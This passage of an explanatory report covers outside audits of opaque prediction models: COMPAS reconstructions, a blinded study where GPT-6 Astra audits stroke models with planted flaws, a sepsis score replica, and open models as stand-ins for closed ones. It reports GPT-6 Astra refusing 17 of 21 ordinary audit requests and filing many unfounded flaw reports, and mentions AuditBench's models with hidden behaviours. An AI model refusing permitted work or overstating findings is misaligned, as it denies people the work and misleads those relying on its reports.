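| Random forest | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Since race hardly improved the predictions, Rudin and colleagues hypothesised that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. They could reproduce ProPublica's large race coefficient, but thought the crude age groups probably caused it. They also found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

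The improvement was small but occurred in all four models, and a small improvement can correspond to a noticeable difference between groups. If half the people in the data are Black and their scores are higher by d, adding race to a model lowers the average squared error by about d²/4. In the linear model, the average squared error fell by 0.472² − 0.464² ≈ 0.0075, which gives a d of about 0.17. For a defendant in their late twenties, being two and a half years younger raises the score by the same amount. These results are therefore compatible with a modest racial gap, but they can't show where it comes from.

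The weak role of criminal history is surprising for a score meant to predict crime. This may be because COMPAS relies heavily on items the researchers lacked, including a question about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Errors in the researchers' data or in what officials entered into COMPAS could also explain it. Rudin and colleagues found one person with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had a violent score of 1, the lowest possible. Without the formula, they could not tell whether this was a mistake.

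### The maker's reply

The Harvard Data Science Review published the paper with several invited commentaries, including one by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe. Rudin and colleagues quote and answer that commentary in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

Jackson and Mendoza wrote that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a complete technical one. They said the guide is for practitioners and does not discuss how the model transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues replied, "It is an equation!" and suggested that the true formula replaces age with some function of age, as they had conjectured.

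Northpointe did not defend the straight-line formula, and its explanation makes sense only if the published formula is incomplete. This supports the reconstruction's general finding that age has a non-linear effect, but does not confirm the particular curve. Readers still take the published formula literally. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) presents it as the way COMPAS calculates the violent score.

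The reply did more to weaken the claim about criminal history. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis for the general score, treating all charges with the same date as one arrest, and saw a somewhat clearer lower edge when they plotted the remainders against criminal involvement. They accepted that cleaner records might let researchers recover the role of criminal history. At least part of that role's apparent weakness may therefore have come from using the wrong input.

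Another objection concerned age at first arrest. The researchers had tested whether any effect of age remained after the subtraction by comparing models with and without current age, but both included age at first arrest. Because the two ages are correlated, even the models without current age could have picked up a remaining age effect. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none, but this does not fully answer the objection to the test's design.

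Their conclusion about race was also vulnerable, because it depended on vocational and educational items that they did not have and expected to be highly correlated with race. Their analysis is a good reason to distrust ProPublica's 45% figure, but it does not show that the true figure is close to zero.

Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues objected that defendants do not have this access. They cited *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS because the score is only advisory. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, wrote in another commentary that a judge who can't see how the formula works is no better able than the defence to evaluate the score.

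In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova argued that even a simple public formula would not be enough, because scores only inform decisions. To judge whether COMPAS treats people fairly, outsiders would also have to know how judges use its scores. Shawn Bushway of the RAND Corporation warned of drift, in which a risk score becomes less accurate as new treatment programmes change who reoffends.

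The rejoinder also criticised ProPublica's use of individual cases. ProPublica had compared a white defendant who scored 1 with a Black defendant who scored 6 and had a less serious record. It reported that the white defendant had three drink-driving offences, but Rudin and colleagues found only two such cases in the county's database, both from the same day. They argued that in records with so many errors, it is easy to find pairs that seem to show discrimination.

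### Comparing the scores with what defendants did

Tan and colleagues applied Distill-and-Compare to the same Florida records. They compared a surrogate for the COMPAS scores with an outcome model, which predicts who reoffended. They did not try to recover the formula.

The two models have the same readable form:

prediction = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are characteristics such as age or number of prior offences, and each h is a curve showing how much its characteristic adds to the prediction. When the model predicts reoffending, the sum is in log-odds. Because the models add up these curves, Tan and colleagues could subtract one model's curve for age from the other's.

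The comparison is meaningful only if the scores and outcomes are on compatible scales. For COMPAS, the log-odds of reoffending rose roughly linearly with the score, so the researchers did not need to transform the score. They retrained both models many times on different parts of the data to see which differences were larger than chance would produce.

| Characteristic | COMPAS surrogate compared with the outcome model |
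|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Similar over most of the range |
| Age 20 to 70 | Similar |
| Age 18 and 19 | Surrogate gives low risk, while actual risk appears to be highest |
| Age over 70 | Different, but only 0.5% of people were this old |
| Race | Surrogate gives more risk to Black defendants and less to white ones |
| Gender | Surrogate gives more risk to women and less to men |

The result for gender is easy to check without a surrogate. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offers a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

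The result for race is harder to interpret. The records contain arrests, not crimes, so if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the outcome model will overstate their risk too. In that case, the real gap between score and behaviour would be larger than the one Tan and colleagues found. The gap could also be smaller or absent, because the surrogate did not match COMPAS closely. Its root mean square error was about 2 points on the ten-point scale, enough to move many people from low risk to medium.

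A more flexible model didn't help, as a linear model, the additive model and a random forest all had errors of about 2 points. More data barely helped either. When Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people to the surrogate's training data, the error fell only from 2.00 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people in total gave an error of about 2.1.

The likely reason was missing inputs. To test for these, Tan and colleagues measured the correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors. It was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, compared with between 0 and 0.03 for the other three scores they studied. The COMPAS correlation is weak but clearly above zero, and it correctly indicated missing inputs, since the Florida records contain none of the vocational, educational or substance abuse items.

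These gaps may also explain why the two studies disagree about the youngest defendants. In the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues, being 18 or 19 raises the score more than any later age, while the surrogate gives people of that age a low risk. Rudin and colleagues argue that the surrogate mixes the effect of age with the effects of missing items that are correlated with age. For example, if 18-year-olds report fewer drug problems, their average score could be low even though their age adds a lot to it. But only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so either study could also be wrong because it had too few of them. If researchers could query COMPAS freely, as some have done with clinical prediction models, they could settle this by changing only a person's age.

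### Why models that fit the same scores disagree about race

Two models can fit the same scores but assign different effects to race. Suppose a group of Black defendants are all 20, a group of white defendants are all 24, and the groups are otherwise identical. On the age curve for the violent score, age contributes −2.285 at 20 and −2.794 at 24, so the Black defendants score 0.509 points higher. ProPublica's age groups put everyone under 25 together, so a model that uses them can fit these scores only by adding 0.509 points for being Black. A model that uses the curve fits them equally well without adding anything for race.

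Real groups overlap in age, so researchers can partly separate the effects of age and race by comparing Black and white defendants of the same age. A better age curve helps with this, but not with inputs that are missing altogether. Suppose COMPAS adds one point for trouble finding work, which 57% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants have. Black defendants would then score 0.17 points higher on average, the same gap as in the rough calculation from the reconstruction. A formula that ignored work and added 0.17 points for being Black would give the same averages, so an outsider without the answers about work could not tell from the averages which formula was real.

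Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, deal with this problem by studying every model of a given type that predicts the scores almost as well as a chosen reference model. For each one, they calculate how much it relies on a characteristic:

reliance = error after shuffling the characteristic among people / error before shuffling.

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the characteristic, and a value of 2 means its error doubles without that characteristic. The lowest and highest values among all the good models give a range. If at least one of these models relies on race as much as COMPAS does, the range includes the true value for COMPAS. This assumption is much weaker than ProPublica's, which was that one particular regression was right.

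Fisher and colleagues concluded from the Florida data that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the COMPAS score. This conclusion is consistent with the modest gap discussed above.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) uses a similar approach and finds accurate models that do not rely on race. Race tended to matter only in models that made little use of criminal history. However, these models predicted reoffending, not COMPAS scores, so they are only indirect evidence about the score Northpointe built.

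Researchers can also reach different conclusions because they mean different things by an effect of race. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) used an algorithm and background assumptions to draw a causal diagram of the variables in the Florida data. No causal path in their diagram leads from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction. But Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5. Under the diagram, this whole difference comes from unmeasured factors connected with both race and the score, possibly including where people live. Such an effect is called "spurious", but Rho and colleagues argue that it should still count as unfair when it affects an algorithm's output. Under a different diagram, some of the 25 points could count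 as a direct or indirect effect of race.

Some questions about race can be answered without a model of COMPAS. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) measures how well the COMPAS score predicts race. The score distinguishes Black defendants from others only slightly less well than it distinguishes people with a new arrest from people without one. This result holds whichever formula produced the scores, but it can't show which answers raised a particular defendant's score.

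## Clinical prediction models copied through queries: a blinded test

Outsiders who study COMPAS cannot enter an invented defendant and see the score. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how much an auditor can learn when it can enter invented cases. They built models that predict what happens to stroke patients, secretly added an error to most of them, and had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audit them all. Because they had planted the errors, they could check whether the auditor found them.

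### Eight clean models and 24 flawed copies

The patient records came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang used 25 facts that doctors recorded when each patient entered the trial, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. They trained four kinds of model to predict death within six months: a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees like Rotterdam's, and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. They trained the same four kinds to predict death or dependency on others, making eight models in all.

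The training data covered patients who entered the trial up to March 1995, and the researchers set aside the 7,686 later patients for testing. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79 in the later patients.

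The researchers made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. If f(x) is the original model's log-odds for patient x, the flawed copy calculates

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x),

where δ(x) is the flaw.

| Flaw | Effect on the predictions | When the auditor counted as finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup with too low a risk | Log-odds fall by 1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision | The reported group overlaps enough with the real one, and the reported shift is −0.5 or lower |
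| Reversed risk factor | A factor known to worsen the outcome, such as an irregular heartbeat, now lowers the risk | The report names the factor |
| Implausible step | Log-odds jump or drop by 1.0 above some age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke | The report names the input, has the right direction and puts the step close to the real one |

These errors are large, since subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds turns a risk of 50% into 27% and a risk of 20% into 8%. When the flaw reverses a factor's effect, δ(x) is minus twice the normal effect. If drowsiness normally adds 0.8, the flaw subtracts 1.6, so a drowsy patient's log-odds end up 0.8 lower than an alert patient's.

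The judging program measured the overlap between two groups by dividing the number of patients in both by the number in at least one, and required a result of 0.5 or more. For example, if the planted group had 1,000 patients, the reported group had 1,200, and they shared 800, the overlap would be 800/1,400, or about 0.57, which is enough.

Liu and Yang fixed these rules before the first audit. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions and was not told that any had planted flaws. It had no access to patient records or the audited model's internals, and could only write short programs that sent invented patients to the model and received their log-odds. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 programs. The researchers searched the programs for attempts to look inside the model and found none in these audits.

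### Writing a surrogate from queries

Each audit had to include a surrogate, a formula with up to three types of term. A linear term multiplies an input by a fixed number. A hinge term, b × max(x − k, 0), is zero until the input x reaches k and then changes linearly, so the formula's slope can change at k. A product term multiplies two inputs, so for yes-or-no inputs it adds something only when both are present.

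A small invented surrogate for the risk of death might be

log-odds = −4 + 0.03 × age + 0.05 × max(age − 70, 0) + 0.9 × D + 0.2 × H + 0.4 × D × H,

where D is 1 for a drowsy patient and H is 1 for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. An auditor could work out every number here from queries. The log-odds rise by 0.03 between ages 60 and 61 but by 0.08 between 80 and 81, so the slope must increase by 0.05 somewhere in between, and a few more queries would place the change at 70.

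The auditor can find the product term by querying the model about four 80-year-olds who differ only in whether they are drowsy and whether they have an irregular heartbeat. The log-odds are −1.1 for the patient with neither condition, −0.2 with drowsiness alone, −0.9 with the irregular heartbeat alone and 0.4 with both. Drowsiness alone adds 0.9 and the irregular heartbeat alone adds 0.2, so without a product term the log-odds for the patient with both would be 0.0. The product term adds the remaining 0.4.

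The surrogates in the study were much longer, with a median of 128 terms. For a formula of that length, it is easier to query the model on thousands of invented patients and fit all the numbers at once. Liu and Yang compared these surrogates with a standard 42-term formula that they fitted to each model themselves, as an analyst might.

| Model under audit | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst's formula | Average error in log-odds, GPT-6 Astra |
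|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 |

For a patient with a 50% risk, an error of 0.126 is about 3 percentage points and an error of 0.269 is about 7. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were therefore quite faithful, and more faithful than the analyst's, but they had three times as many terms. The study didn't test a longer formula from the analyst.

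A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss the flaw. The analyst's formula had only two product terms, both involving age, so it could not represent, for example, the flaw that lowered the predicted risk of the 6% of patients who had taken aspirin and had visible damage on a brain scan. Yet its R² was at least 0.904 for all 32 models.

Access to a model's weights made little difference. GPT-6 Astra's average R² on the two clean neural networks was 0.951 when it could also read the weights and 0.947 through queries alone. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study of networks trained on simulated patients, reported a similar result. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, with or without the weights. When it had the weights but could not run calculations, it became unreliable on networks with about 3,500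 weights.

### How many flaws the auditor found

In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, in which a disorder of spatial perception lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. This was the smallest reversal, with a normal effect of 0.29, compared with at least 0.44 for the others. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is effectively based on 24 tests, and the 95% interval is fairly wide, from 80% to 99%.

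A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws. They knew which three kinds of flaw it should look for, and gave it a list of factors known to worsen stroke outcomes. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and plan the search itself. But its instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the test can't show whether it would notice a kind it hadn't been told about.

The earlier study included a more realistic error. Liu and Yang trained a network on simulated records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take patients home to die. The network therefore underestimated these women's risk of death. GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six audits in which it could run calculations. A script found it in under a second, but put the age cutoff at 70 instead of 65.

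Researchers also test auditors of language models with planted errors. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 language models with hidden behaviours, and the investigator did best with black-box tools.

### Why most of the checkable reports failed

GPT-6 Astra reported many problems besides the planted ones. A program could check 1,089 of its 1,132 reports by querying the model again, and 655 of those 1,089 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail.

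To pass, a reported subgroup or step had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25, and a supposedly reversed risk factor had to lower the risk on average. After seeing the results, the researchers sorted the failures into three categories, shown in the last three columns below.

| Type of report | Checkable | Passed | Present but too small | True only for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
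| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were small steps in the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines, the two kinds of model built from steps. GPT-6 Astra reported about 20 problems per audit of these models, but only 1.5 per audit of a logistic regression. The steps that were too small had a median size of 0.15, which changes a 50% risk by less than 4 percentage points. The reports described the models correctly, but few doctors would want anyone to spend time fixing such small steps.

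Reports that the model had a risk factor the wrong way round were much less reliable than reports of steps. The researchers could not find 55% of the reported reversals in the model, compared with 9% of the steps. Of the 22 reversals that passed, at least 21 had been planted, so at most one of the 92 that had not been planted passed. This is worrying because a hospital would probably take a reversed risk factor more seriously than a small step.

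The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of these audits, and in 11 the researchers couldn't find it in the model.

When a model had a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra listed it first in 68 of 72 audits. The order of the list is therefore useful for a model with a serious flaw, but a hospital does not know in advance whether its model has one. Three quarters of the models in the study were flawed, probably far more than in practice. If 100 of 1,000 models had such a flaw, then at the same rates GPT-6 Astra would list it first for about 94 of them, but would also list at least one item for about 790 of the 900 clean models. Checking the first item on each list with a program would reduce the 790 to about 225, some of which might be real defects that nobody had planted.

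For this reason, a success rate of 96% means little without the rate of false alarms. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents in which auditors report sensitivity and specificity together or not at all. Sensitivity is the share of flawed models in which the auditor finds the flaw, and specificity is the share of clean models that the auditor clears. If any problem reported in a clean model counts as a false alarm, GPT-6 Astra's specificity was only 12.5%.

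### Faithful to the model, but not always true of patients

A surrogate can describe a model correctly and still be wrong about patients. In one of the flawed copies, the log-odds of death dropped by 1.0 above the age of 78. An accurate surrogate of that copy has to include the drop, even though stroke patients' risk of death does not really fall at that age. Clean models can also contain false patterns, because training picks up coincidences in the data.

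To see how often this happened, Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to list every relationship in a model that it would not expect from medical knowledge. In a typical audit of a clean model, it listed 58. They then tested these relationships on the later patients, using a regression that adjusted for all 25 inputs. They counted a relationship as holding if it had the predicted direction and its 95% interval excluded zero.

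For comparison, a program scanned the original training data for the strongest relationships without using any model. The researchers also tested random pairs of inputs, and relationships that doctors already accept.

| Source of the relationships | Number proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed the same test in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% of 103 |
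| Scan of the training data | 101 | 28% | 30% of 82 |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% of 17 |
| Established risk factors | 17 | 100% | 100% of 17 |

The scan's rate in the third column is higher partly because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. After the check on the training data, the two sources were about equally good. They also found mostly the same relationships. The scan had found 16 of the 19 distinct relationships from GPT-6 Astra that passed both tests, so reading the models added only three that a search of the data had missed.

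Some of the relationships that failed could still be real, since even several thousand patients may be too few to detect a small effect. But an outsider who finds an unexpected pattern in a medical model should not treat it as a discovery before testing it on patients. GPT-6 Astra's estimates of which patterns would hold were only a weak guide.

Agreement between several models doesn't solve this problem if they learned from the same patients. In the earlier study, Liu and Yang trained three networks on different random samples from one simulated group of patients. All three learned that the same two laboratory values lowered risk in combination, although the rule that generated the data contained no such effect.

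### Conditions that made the test easier

GPT-6 Astra had a complete list of the inputs and instructions for entering each one. The researchers who studied COMPAS lacked most of the items used in the general score, and an auditor cannot vary an input without knowing it exists.

The test also allowed many queries, since one program could send a whole table of invented patients. The only limits Liu and Yang describe are 60 seconds and 20,000 characters of output for each program. A company that sells access to its model could charge for each query or block anyone who sends thousands. The tool also returned exact log-odds, whereas COMPAS gives officials a score from 1 to 10, which would hide many small effects.

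The models were small, with 25 inputs that fit in one row of a table, and they did not change during the test. An auditor could therefore combine answers from the first and last minutes without worrying about drift.

The result also depends on the wording of the task. In the earlier study, GPT-6 Astra received the weights and a one-sentence general instruction, but no tools, and declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network. One reason it gave was that nobody had defined what the predictions should be compared with. The refusals ended when a longer instruction told it to choose a reasonable definition and continue, and Liu and Yang used that instruction again for the stroke models. They acknowledge that GPT-6 Astra may also have been exposed to published results from the stroke trial, though this matters more for the medical relationships than for finding the flaws.

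The accuracy of a hospital's model also depends on the data it receives. If a laboratory changes its units or a ward stops recording a measurement, the model can make bad predictions for real patients even though its responses to invented queries haven't changed.

### A hospital score that outsiders rebuilt without queries

In 2022, the health news site STAT and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology investigated such a change in data, focusing on commercial scores that warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. One score came from Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to many American hospitals, and another from Dascena. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), the technical supplement to STAT's article, explains that the team could not get the companies' models, so they trained their own using the published lists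 of inputs.

The team produced a partial replica of each score. The inputs were roughly right, though the team had to approximate some of Epic's. It fitted the weights to the records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. The team did not know what kind of model the companies used, so it tried both a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements hour by hour. It had no scores from the real systems, so it could not measure how closely its replicas matched them.

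Yang and colleagues trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later ones.

| Inputs | Model | AUC, 2008–2010 | AUC, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's | Neural network | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| Epic's | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Epic's, without diagnosis codes | Neural network | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Epic's, without diagnosis codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.633 |
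| Dascena's | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.640 |

The neural network became hardly better than guessing with Epic's inputs. Yang and colleagues concluded that a major cause was the hospital's switch to a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, because a model trained on the old codes could not use the new ones. Without the codes, the neural network's loss shrank from 0.204 to 0.045.

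But the logistic regression lost about 0.08 either way, so the codes don't explain its decline. The first version of Epic's real score was a logistic regression, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), so the most dramatic result in the 2022 study came from a kind of model that Epic did not use. Yang and colleagues warned that their results do not directly reflect how the commercial models perform, and that hospitals might retrain a model to prevent such a decline.

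Hospitals that had the real score could test it on their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from three studies, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. STAT was right to be suspicious of the score. However, an average over several hospitals cannot show whether accuracy fell over time, so these tests do not confirm the decline in the replica. Wong and colleagues suggest other reasons for the poor results, including the use of antibiotics as an input, though a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

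Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

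That threshold was 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another, so the same score means different things in each. Accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a version trained on local patients and found AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94 under three common definitions. They detected no drift, but their data covered less than six months, so they could easily have missed a rare event like the change in diagnosis codes.

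By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. Outsiders rebuilding the score today would have to choose one health system's version, and their findings might not apply to another's. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the model, so a hospital can check its own version much more easily than outsiders can.

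## Closed language models studied through open ones

Liu and Yang's stroke models had only 25 inputs, so an auditor could vary them systematically, but a large language model accepts any text. Researchers who want to know why a language model gives an answer often use mechanistic interpretability, in which they record the model's intermediate values while it reads a text, change some of them and see how the output changes. This requires the model's weights, which the companies behind the leading models withhold. Outside researchers therefore study open-weight models, which anyone can download, and hope that the findings also hold for closed ones.

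There is some basis for hoping that findings about open models also apply to closed ones. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word after it will come next. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that they appear in models of various sizes and tend to occupy similar positions. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites research that found similar algorithms in models of different sizes, although the components that carry them out vary.

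Researchers can learn much less by studying a closed model directly. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that a product like ChatGPT may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, so outsiders can't tell which part produced a behaviour. They conclude that outsiders can use a closed model to prove that something is possible, but cannot study its internal mechanisms.

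### Three kinds of agreement

In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues at Meta proposed three measures of how well an open model stands in for a closed one. Prediction fidelity is how closely the two models' answers and confidence match. Attribution fidelity is how similarly their outputs change when a sentence is removed from the text. Mechanistic fidelity is how similarly their internal values change after the same removal, and measuring it requires the weights of both models.

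Outsiders can measure prediction and attribution fidelity through an interface if it returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. Just before a model calculates these probabilities, its internal state is a long list of numbers, z. Each token t has its own list of the same length, u_t. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, written z · u_t. The log-probability of the token is z · u_t − C, where C depends on every token in the vocabulary. For a true-or-false question,

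log P(true) − log P(false) = (z · u_true − C) − (z · u_false − C)

= z · (u_true − u_false).

An outsider can compute a model's log-odds between two tokens even if the interface shows only a few tokens, because the normalizing constant C cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. The log-odds directly measure the model's internal state along one direction. A sentence's attribution is the log-odds with the full text minus the log-odds with that sentence removed.

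Suppose two models read a three-sentence passage and have to say whether lorries may use a bridge.

| Text | Log-odds of "true", model A | Log-odds of "true", model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Without "The council lifted the weight limit in May" | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Without "Lorries from the quarry cross every morning" | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Without "The bridge is green" | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Both models give "true" a probability of about 95%, but A relies on the council's decision and B on the lorries from the quarry. The attributions are 2.5, 0.2 and 0 for A, and 0.2, 2.5 and 0 for B, so the R² between the two sets is only 0.14. A researcher who used A to explain B's answer would name the wrong sentence.

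### Eleven models and a reading test

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They ran five open models themselves, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, and queried the other six through interfaces. They treat all six as closed, but three are open Llama models, and only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are closed.

The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage to read. The researchers removed one sentence at a time, including the question and each sentence of the instructions, making 27,516 removals in total. They also removed single words and tried other tests, such as WinoGrande, in which a model chooses between two ways to fill a gap.

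| Models and test | Median R², predictions | Median R², attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Open with closed, BoolQ, sentences removed | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All pairs, BoolQ, sentences removed | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| All pairs, BoolQ, words removed | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| All pairs, WinoGrande | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Results varied widely around the medians. On BoolQ, attribution fidelity between open and closed models ranged from 0.03 to 0.56, so a researcher who picks an open model without checking how well it matches the closed one may get a very poor substitute.

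Random variation explains little of the disagreement. When the researchers repeated the test five times, the results were stable enough that even the noisiest pair of models could have reached an R² of 0.91. Gemini returned identical results all five times, but their correlation with its results from about two months earlier was only 0.925, which suggests that the service had changed in between.

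The R² values of 0.67 for predictions and 0.40 for attributions are not really comparable, so they do not show that models agree on answers more than on reasons. Most models give high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", so two models that are usually right will have a high R² for predictions even if their levels of confidence are otherwise unrelated. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the R² between open and closed models was 0.43 for predictions and 0.39 for attributions. Among the subset that both models answered correctly, the figures were 0.19 and 0.53.

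Much of the agreement on predictions is therefore just agreement on which answer is right. The attribution figure is more robust. It fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.37, when the researchers counted only sentences from the passages. But even 0.40 leaves 60% of the variation unexplained, so it is a weak basis for saying why a closed model gave a particular answer.

### Why attention is a poor guide to causes

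A mechanism called attention controls how much each token in a language model draws on the tokens before it. Researchers sometimes use attention patterns as a rough guide to which parts of a text influence a model's output. These patterns were very similar across the five open models, with a median R² of 0.90. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers differed greatly from the other models' answers, attended to much the same parts of the text. But an open model's average attention explained only about 0.1% of the variation in a closed model's attributions.

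One reason is that attention doesn't show which way a sentence moves the answer. If one sentence in a passage supports "true" and another supports "false", a model may attend strongly to both, though removing them moves the answer in opposite directions. But this is only part of the explanation. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at the size of each sentence's effect, average attention still explained just 20% of the variation, and 14% among sentences from the passages.

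The models' internal states show a similar pattern. If removing a sentence changes the internal state by Δz, the attribution is

Δz · (u_true − u_false).

A change at right angles to the true-or-false direction has no effect on the answer, even if the change is large. The open models agreed closely on the size of Δz (R² of 0.84) but not on how well it aligned with that direction (R² of 0.20). Much of the agreement on size had little to do with content, because removing an instruction disturbs every model. The R² for size fell to 0.60 when only passage sentences were included.

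The researchers call this the access-validity inversion. Some measures that require the weights agree well across models but provide little evidence about causes, while removing sentences tests causes directly and requires only an interface. They suggest that training makes models' predictions more similar but still allows the models to differ in directions that hardly affect the output. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

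### When an open model can explain a closed one

Chlenski and colleagues also looked for questions on which an open model is a good guide to a closed one. They used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. For each question, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the third of questions where this dependence was strongest, the same sentence most influenced both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions.

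Picking a sentence at random would score 29% in that top third. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would score 63%, so some of Qwen's success is fairly trivial. Qwen's confidence didn't help find these questions, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

The method worked mainly when the answer was "true". A single sentence in the passage often shows that the answer is "true", but "false" may be correct because of something the passage doesn't mention, which leaves no sentence to remove.

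It also worked poorly for errors the open model did not share. When one of the six closed models was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models agreed on the most important sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. When Qwen made the same mistake, they agreed 66% to 80% of the time. Auditors usually want to explain errors, and they can't assume a stand-in will make the same ones.

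The study could not include Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT-5 family, because neither gave users log-probabilities. Estimating extreme probabilities by repeating a question and counting the answers would take too many attempts. GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ sometimes exceeded 30, and at 30 the less likely answer would appear about once in ten trillion attempts. Asking a model to state its probabilities is also unreliable, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it calculates, as Michaelov and colleagues note.

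An auditor could still check whether removing a sentence changes the answer, but this test is much cruder. In the bridge example, both models would still answer "true" whichever single sentence was removed, so the auditor would see no difference between them.

### Translating between models

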